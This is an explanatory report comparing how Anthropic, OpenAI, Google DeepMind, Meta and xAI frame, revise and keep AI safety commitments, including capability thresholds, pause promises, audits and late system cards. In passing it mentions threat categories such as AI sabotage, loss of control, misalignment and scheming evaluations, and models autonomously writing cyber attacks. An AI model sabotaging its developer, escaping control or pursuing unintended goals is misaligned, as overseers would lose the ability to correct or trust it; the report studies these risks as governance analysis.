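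Differences in corporate structure also complicate any comparison of integrated and independent developers. One governance indicator covers whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Anthropic earned praise in July 2025 for being a public benefit corporation. Google DeepMind can't easily match that, however carefully it tests its models, because it is a unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Anthropic's governance grade is a B, while Google DeepMind's is a C-. Some of the gap comes from whistleblowing policies and other practices, but some may only reflect the companies' different legal structures.

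The grades are also harder to check because reviewers choose their own weights. The institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. The panel also applied one of the new indicators unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

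### Open models and the institute's politics

Mistral, a French developer new to the index, came last with 0.33. It replied that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to an AFP report on NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some indicators are hard for such a company to satisfy because it can't monitor people who run its models on their own machines or stop them from removing the safeguards.

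This matters for Meta, which has also released open models. The first edition's reviewers criticised it for doing so, since people could remove the safeguards and use the models to cause harm. Whether that is unfair depends on what the index is for. A developer of open models has fewer ways to prevent misuse, and an index of safety practices should arguably reflect that. But open models also have benefits that the index hardly measures, such as letting outside researchers study them in detail.

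Mistral's objection doesn't fully explain its low score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models, and both ranked above xAI. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to its survey. Mistral has also published no safety framework.

The institute's own politics are a separate concern. When it published the July 2025 edition, Tegmark said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards like those for medicine, food and aeroplanes. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator is how companies respond to proposed safety laws.

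The reviewers grade the companies, but the institute chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence they receive. Some reviewers also campaign on AI. Revanur, for example, founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates regulation. These choices probably help Anthropic, which the reviewers credited with generally positive engagement on policy. They described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety rules.

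The information-sharing grades partly reflect a political disagreement, because people who think a particular safety law is badly written would grade lobbying against it differently. Including such lobbying is still reasonable when judging a company's conduct, and it probably has little effect on the overall order, because Anthropic also leads in domains that have little to do with lobbying, such as current harms.

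### Older and narrower scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started by researchers at Stanford University, measures only what companies disclose. It awards a point for each of 100 indicators that a developer meets, such as revealing what it pays the people who label its training data. That information is useful to the public, but people can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

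*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023. Six months later, its researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators, but this time asked them to prepare the reports themselves. The results therefore depended on the developers' cooperation, much as the institute's survey does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI was not among the 14.

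A third edition, with a revised list of indicators, followed in December 2025. The average score fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. xAI, in its first appearance, tied for last place with 14. IBM came first with 95, although its models are far from the frontier. A company can evidently be very open without facing the hardest safety decisions, so the ranking is a poor guide to how the five companies handle dangerous models.

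AI Lab Watch was closer in purpose to the AI Safety Index. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, used it to assess what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is now useful mainly as a historical record, because it predates xAI's merger with SpaceX and the changes that led the institute's reviewers to criticise four of the five companies for weakening their pause commitments.

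These scorecards also overlap. To score its existential safety domain, the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. The first edition of its scorecard also used the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence. Its indicators for safety frameworks come partly from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings. When the scorecards agree that one company is ahead of another, they are partly relying on the same evidence.

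## What do the published safety frameworks commit each company to?

All five companies have published a safety framework built around capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have such a policy.

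The five frameworks differ most in who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and in whether outsiders check the company's work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta say who decides, while Google DeepMind and xAI don't. Only Anthropic and OpenAI provide for an outside audit, and neither audit examines whether a release was safe.

Companies revise these documents often, so comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, before the merger with SpaceX. The table's Anthropic column is based on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other columns are based on the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the versions in force in early June 2026.

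| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| **Main risks** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI that speeds up AI research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber attack; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Cyber attack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control |
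| **Thresholds** | Four, mostly in words | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Moderate, High and Critical | Benchmark scores for some risks |
| **What crossing one triggers** | Safeguards and public risk analysis | Safeguards at High; possible halt to development at Critical | Safeguards, plus a safety case at Critical | Mitigations before release | No specific safeguard |
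| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer | Not stated |
| **Who can overrule** | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation | Board committee has oversight | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly, of procedures | Of security controls | None | None | None |

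### Which risks count, and how bad they have to be

Every framework covers biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for AI that can do AI research, because such a model could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Meta and xAI cover part of this risk under loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Anthropic and OpenAI each make some safety commitments outside their better-known document. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyber attack, but the company covers that risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet a Californian law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which isn't among the three areas in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

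The companies also differ on how much harm makes a risk severe. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on dangers such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind gives no figures.

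An attack on a power grid that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic under xAI's framework but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A high threshold lets a company concentrate on the worst cases, but it can also leave an event most people would call a disaster outside the company's main safety policy.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Most thresholds are descriptions in words, so someone at the company has to judge whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has four:

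- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

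Anthropic has put numbers on the last threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress made in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If better chips and methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective, because the gains multiply.

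In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this test by clarifying that steady or slowing progress won't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere isn't causing that. The clarification makes sense for that purpose, but it means AI could do a very large share of Anthropic's research without triggering the company's strictest safeguards.

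Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help develop new biological weapons, it recommends protection against theft at roughly level four on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections, known as ASL-3, to more uses of the model. Those protections include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them. Anthropic argues that it can't commit to the stricter standard alone, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development.

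Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. Both promises cover only models that cross the automated research threshold. Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it could do that without a policy. The first version of the policy contained a firmer commitment to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

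OpenAI's thresholds have clearer consequences. A model reaches the High threshold if it would make an existing route to severe harm easier. OpenAI must then add security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). A model reaches the Critical threshold if it would open a new route to severe harm. OpenAI must then protect the model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, and may have to halt development.

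*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but finds a large gap in the sections on safeguards, which don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Even a weak filter could satisfy the requirement if OpenAI's leaders judged it sufficient.

OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models. If it does, it must say so publicly, avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other companies'. These conditions don't allow it to just match a careless competitor, but another company's weak safeguards could still give OpenAI a reason to relax its own.

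Google DeepMind uses a Tracked Capability Level for significant harm and a Critical Capability Level for severe harm. It sets an alert threshold slightly before the critical level to leave time to prepare. A model that reaches the critical level requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind matches each critical level to a degree of protection against theft. For example, a model that could fully automate AI research would need RAND's security level four. These security levels are recommendations, much like those Anthropic makes for the industry.

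Meta's framework has to cover open models, so if Meta plans an open release, it has to assume that attackers will retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This is a harder test than resisting clever prompts, and it is less necessary for the other four frameworks. However, Meta doesn't disclose performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a release.

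xAI does set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. It also lists safety training, filters and instructions to the model, but doesn't connect them to the scores, as the Future of Life Institute found.

### Who decides, and who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Anthropic needs the board's and the Trust's approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world risky anyway. A check is sensible here because every developer could use that argument about the others.

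At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions, including any decision to override the Safety Advisory Group. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves each release and oversees the whole testing and mitigation process. A Director of Alignment and Risk handles much of that process but reports to the Chief AI Officer.

Google DeepMind requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before an outside release. Version 2 of its framework named possible bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but the current version does not specify one. xAI makes staff responsible for particular risks but does not name anyone who decides on a release. It also reserves the right to release a model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks that a benchmark has revealed.

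Outside checks are even less common. Anthropic commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. A company could pass that review while making bad decisions, as long as it followed those procedures.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which could give outsiders more information. It must have an outside expert review the report if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold. At other times the Trust can ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get 30 days to respond and can publish their criticism. At least 200 employees also see the full report, which would make a misleading public version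 harder to hide.

OpenAI's audits are narrower in a different way, with outside auditors checking the security controls that protect models at the High level, such as controls against theft. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit, though an internal team at Meta periodically reviews the company's risk management.

The frameworks of both independent developers include an audit clause, but those of the three integrated developers do not. This is one of the few clear differences between the two groups. However, Google and Meta are large listed companies with general audit departments that might examine AI work anyway.

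### How the five would handle a model that can hack

Cyber attack is a useful risk for comparing the frameworks because some models can already carry out attacks. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, for less than $50 a run in the cheapest cases. The comparison here assumes that each of the five companies has just trained a similar model.

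**Anthropic** has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would turn to its compliance framework. That framework has two tiers, one for meaningful help with attacks and one for carrying out complete attacks autonomously. Anthropic would place the model in a tier, add safeguards and consider how likely and how large the remaining harm was. Its tools include filters, monitoring after release and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. The more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as board approval in some cases, don't refer to cyber attack.

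**OpenAI** would first run automated tests and compile the results in a report on the model's capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group would read it and could ask for deeper tests by experts. If the model crossed a threshold, staff would write another report on the ways it could lead to severe harm, the safeguards for each and the remaining risk. The group would then advise the company's leaders, who would decide.

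OpenAI applied this threshold to Astra before releasing the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from its own tests and experts' assessments. OpenAI didn't wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is how a threshold should work when tests are uncertain.

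**Google DeepMind** sets one critical level for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it substantially helps attackers. Early-warning tests are meant to detect models approaching that level. If a model reached it, staff would build safeguards, have people try to break them and write a safety case for the unnamed governance function to approve. They would repeat the assessment if a later version had meaningful new abilities. These safeguards against misuse apply only to models that Google releases outside the company, so they would do little to stop an employee from misusing an internal version.

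**Meta** has the most measurable test. The company lists three catastrophic cyber outcomes, and for two of them the model first attempts a set of simple hacking challenges. A low score means the risk is moderate or lower. A high score leads to harder challenges, which help determine whether the risk is High. Meta would then weigh the model's help to attackers against its help to defenders. It could give defenders better access, check users' identities or limit how many requests they make. The third outcome has no specific threshold.

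**xAI** would have the least guidance from its framework. The framework lists hacking among the abilities to test with benchmarks but sets no score that a model must stay below. The company models specific threats only for biological and chemical weapons. It could restrict the model to trusted users or shut a system down, but no result on a hacking test would require it to.

A company that combined Meta's scored tests, OpenAI's two reports and Google DeepMind's safety case would have a stricter cyber policy than any of the five companies has now.

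### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI similarly scored each of the twelve published frameworks as a whole, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from industries with long experience of danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible.

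| | SaferAI study, 2025 | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The median score for all twelve was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so all of them could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices. Even 54% is low, but the study compares a very young field with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents.

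Governance is the easiest area to improve because companies can copy practices from other industries, whereas nobody has a well-tested way to measure whether an AI model might escape control. A company that combined the best governance practices in the group would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

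All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. They use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on plans to discover dangers they hadn't already listed. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account. Phrases such as "may consider" are so loose that it is hard to show a company broke a commitment.

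Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is surprising, because Meta trails well behind in the AI Safety Index overall. But the lead is only one percentage point, which means very little when people have to judge 65 criteria. The study also scores only what companies promise in the documents, and gives more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. Meta can do fairly well under this method by describing its threat scenarios and decisions in detail. The index also counts conduct outside the documents, where Meta does worse. When the index's reviewers graded the newer frameworks alone, Google DeepMind came out slightly ahead.

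The study gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the score is now mainly of historical interest. The new policy would probably gain points for its outside reviews and the Trust's new powers, but lose some for replacing fixed lists of future safeguards with a promise to make a strong argument. Google DeepMind and Meta have also revised their frameworks since the study. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its framework in June 2026, so its score is more likely to still apply.

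### What the law adds

Until recently, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

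A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The publicity from a case would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

A commitment's legal force also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic uses its compliance framework to satisfy SB 53 and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It probably wouldn't break the law if it skipped the yearly outside review promised in the voluntary policy, but its cyber tiers are in the compliance framework and have legal force. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May, when it published its governance framework for California and the European Union and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its wider practices.

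The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in some other way.

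Under the code, companies should set measurable risk thresholds and make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works. Internal auditors should support that person, with outside auditors where appropriate. Google DeepMind's public framework describes no such role, though Google may cover it in documents it gives the AI Office privately.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar rules on publishing a framework, but SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would each have to add an outside check that their current frameworks lack.

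## Have the companies kept their commitments?

In their early safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised to hold back a model that they couldn't make safe enough. All four have since weakened that promise, though there is no public evidence that any of them broke it before then. The clearer failures were in publishing safety documents. Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model in 2025 with a late or missing system card, and xAI also missed its own deadline for finishing its framework.

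### How the pause commitments changed

| | Older promise | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024: put a model on hold, or add further checks, if it nears a critical level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: a hold is one possible response, and Google's use of the framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar rules |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if "high" or lower | April 2025: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
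| **Anthropic** | September 2023: don't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | February 2026: delay the most capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| **Meta** | February 2025: stop development at Critical, and don't release at High, unless safeguards lower the risk | April 2026: put safeguards in place before release |

Google's original commitment allowed it to run more precise tests instead of pausing, but it also promised that no model would reach a critical level without suitable security. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google has since effectively voided its pause commitment. They also criticised Meta's new framework for covering a narrower set of risks and giving the board no power over releases.

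Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It couldn't release a model that still scored "high" with safeguards, and had to stop developing one that still scored "critical". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the second score with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. For releases, this may lead to the same decisions, since good safeguards would also have lowered the old score. The rule for the most dangerous models changed more, because OpenAI's leaders now decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue development.

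OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. According to Fortune (2025), this made testing for disinformation voluntary where it had been mandatory.

Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it sounded. Before 2026, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, though it would then have had to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. Anthropic could also revise the policy at any time. Even so, many people understood the policy as a promise to stop, and some critics recall Anthropic employees describing it that way.

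In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic replaced its promise before reaching the higher levels that might have forced it to stop. But anyone who joined or supported the company because of that promise has lost what they were relying on.

### Duties that depend on competitors

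Anthropic's two promises to delay a model have limits. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if Anthropic is delaying a model while in the lead, it can stop waiting once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything.

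Neither of the policy's promises to delay applies if several companies have similar models and at least one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. This is fairly likely when there are several companies at the frontier. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains both promises.

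OpenAI's clause on competitors also requires the company to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes anything. Fortune reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the clause's critics.

Meta's 2025 framework took competitors into account in a less obvious way. A model reached the Critical level if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might not count if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

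Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards. A second company relaxes its own until they are only slightly better, and a third does the same. The second and third may both have followed their frameworks, but all three models now have weak safeguards. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

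Conditional promises can also help companies cooperate, because a company that will stop if its competitors stop gives them a reason to do so, as long as everyone can check who has stopped. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. As the Future of Life Institute points out, no company offered to go first. None of them defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

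### The companies' reasons and the reviewers' reply

Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. It argued that less careful developers would set the pace and that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

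Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. The first was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

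The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have complied easily by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but argued that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

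OpenAI presented its competitor clause as a response to changes at the frontier. Google argued in its 2025 framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them. Semafor reported that Hassabis made a similar case in public, suggesting that no single company could slow AI development without regulation. Meta's reasons are less clear.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers replied that such conditions give companies an incentive to race to the bottom. They thought the problem applied to all the developers, because each can avoid strict rules when its competitors don't follow similar ones. They also wanted Anthropic to restore its old commitment and Google DeepMind to reverse its own retreat.

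Much of this disagreement depends on whether other companies would follow if one paused. A company that pauses alone might give up its influence for little benefit, but if others would follow, dropping the promise to pause also removes a chance to slow everyone down. Anthropic can point to some influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This doesn't show that competitors would copy a pause, because publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

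Later events weaken the claim that a company can't slow down alone. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both delays were short and followed serious incidents, though, and a company might find it much harder to stop for a year.

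### What the four retreats have in common

Google weakened its promises first, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google and Meta are integrated developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic are independent. This fits the theory that competition puts similar pressure on all of them. It also counts against the idea that a rich parent company protects safety commitments, because Google weakened its promises before Anthropic did, despite having less reason to worry about funding. Anthropic's safety mission didn't prevent it from weakening its promise, though the promise lasted longer than Google's or OpenAI's.

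Anthropic's retreat may have influenced Meta, which changed its framework two months later, but Google and OpenAI had already changed theirs a year before.

The changes may have causes other than competition. All four companies' models were getting closer to the thresholds, so the promises were becoming harder to keep. New laws may also have encouraged softer wording, because a developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own framework. But California passed its law in September 2025, too late to explain the earlier changes at Google and OpenAI. Companies also have a reason to blame competitors, since this sounds better than admitting they want more revenue. With only four cases, it is hard to separate these causes.

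The pause policies are still changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). The framework might bring back some of what Anthropic removed, but a proposal for lawmakers would not bind the company.

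### Late, thin and missing system cards

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new models. xAI didn't make that promise, but it joined the other four in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and be open about how they applied it, but not to publish a system card on the day of each release.

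| Model | Released | What the company published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card on 25 February | Published as it gave more subscribers access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card in mid-April; fuller report in June | The first release was "experimental" |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Model card on release, with few details of tests for severe risks | No delay to explain |
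| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | None at release, though an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation that the release was experimental is weak, because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and the label didn't make it any harder to misuse. The first model card also didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers couldn't tell how close the model was to a critical level. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

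OpenAI had a better argument for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, which was faster and cheaper than its most capable reasoning models. But GPT-4.1 was also better at coding than the earlier GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a system card. The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which models count as "frontier", so it has considerable freedom in how it applies this promise.

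xAI's delay was the longest in the table. For six weeks people could use Grok 4, which xAI called the most intelligent model in the world, without any published account of its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. They worked for xAI's competitors, but they were right that the document was missing.

Anthropic doesn't appear in the table because it released its main 2025 models with system cards. A company can also publish promptly and still tell readers very little, as Meta did with Llama 4.

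### The 2026 flagship models

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a useful outside check on the five companies' newer models. Its reviewers found large differences in how much the companies had tested and reported:

- **Anthropic** earned credit for its research and scheming tests. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the model's release.
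- **OpenAI**, despite its broad range of tests, disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its own staff had started using the model.
- **Google DeepMind** reported its results in slightly less detail than Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Meta** had run more internal and external tests than before, but none for manipulation.
- **xAI** had what one reviewer called "gaping holes", including no results on whether its model could do AI research.

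This suggests that all five now report at least some safety testing, an improvement on 2025, when documents were missing. But the reviewers' grades don't show how soon after a release each company published, and the evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it excludes later models such as Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber attacks, and described the safeguards it would need. This information is useful, but a developer's own announcement doesn't replace a full set of test results.

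### How xAI changed its framework

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework on 20 August, the same day as Grok 4's model card. Grok 4 had therefore been available for six weeks before xAI had a finished safety policy.

The final version also dropped capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Its numerical limits mostly concern how a model behaves. For example, xAI aims for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests that it should refuse, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test.

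Unlike a capability threshold, a refusal test measures only how often a model helps when asked. A model might know enough to help make a biological weapon and still pass xAI's test by refusing nearly every request. If someone stole the model or found a way around its training, its refusals would offer little protection. xAI's honesty limit is also very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

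Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something new or just lowered its standards. Anthropic publishes such a record, which makes its weakened commitments easier to find than those of less open companies.

### Broken, rewritten or never promised

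xAI's missed deadline is the clearest broken promise, because xAI set the date itself and published about three months late. Anthropic has broken smaller ones. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these failures had posed minimal risk. Outsiders have to trust that judgement, but Anthropic did disclose them voluntarily.

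Whether Google broke a promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what counts as a release. Most users would probably consider a model released once they could use it. By that definition, Google at least failed to meet the purpose of its 2023 commitment, because users had no safety report for the first three weeks.

The pause commitments belong in a different group because the companies rewrote them before they had to stop anything. Anthropic made some of its earlier changes shortly before a promise would have applied. In March 2025, it dropped its original promise to define the tests for its next safety level before developing models at the current one. On 14 May, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

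Anthropic argued that the biological threats it was worried about were more likely to come from many people getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic changed the requirement a week before it applied and will struggle to convince people that the timing was a coincidence.

The 2026 rewrite raises the same concern. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. Anthropic says it wanted to make the change before reaching the higher levels. That is more honest than ignoring a rule after crossing the threshold, but a commitment has little value if a company can withdraw it whenever keeping it starts to look difficult.

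OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1. Its commitments covered significant or frontier models, and it said that GPT-4.1 wasn't one. xAI did not publish a card on the day it released Grok 4, but it had made no specific promise to do so. Both omissions left the public with less information, but neither shows that a company broke its word.

### Enforcement

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have fined any of the five companies for breaking a safety framework or publishing a system card late. Most of the failures above happened before the relevant laws took effect.

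Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A delay like the one for Grok 4 could now break the law, although a company might argue that a limited or experimental release does not count. A developer that makes a significant change to the framework it uses to comply must also publish its reasons within 30 days.

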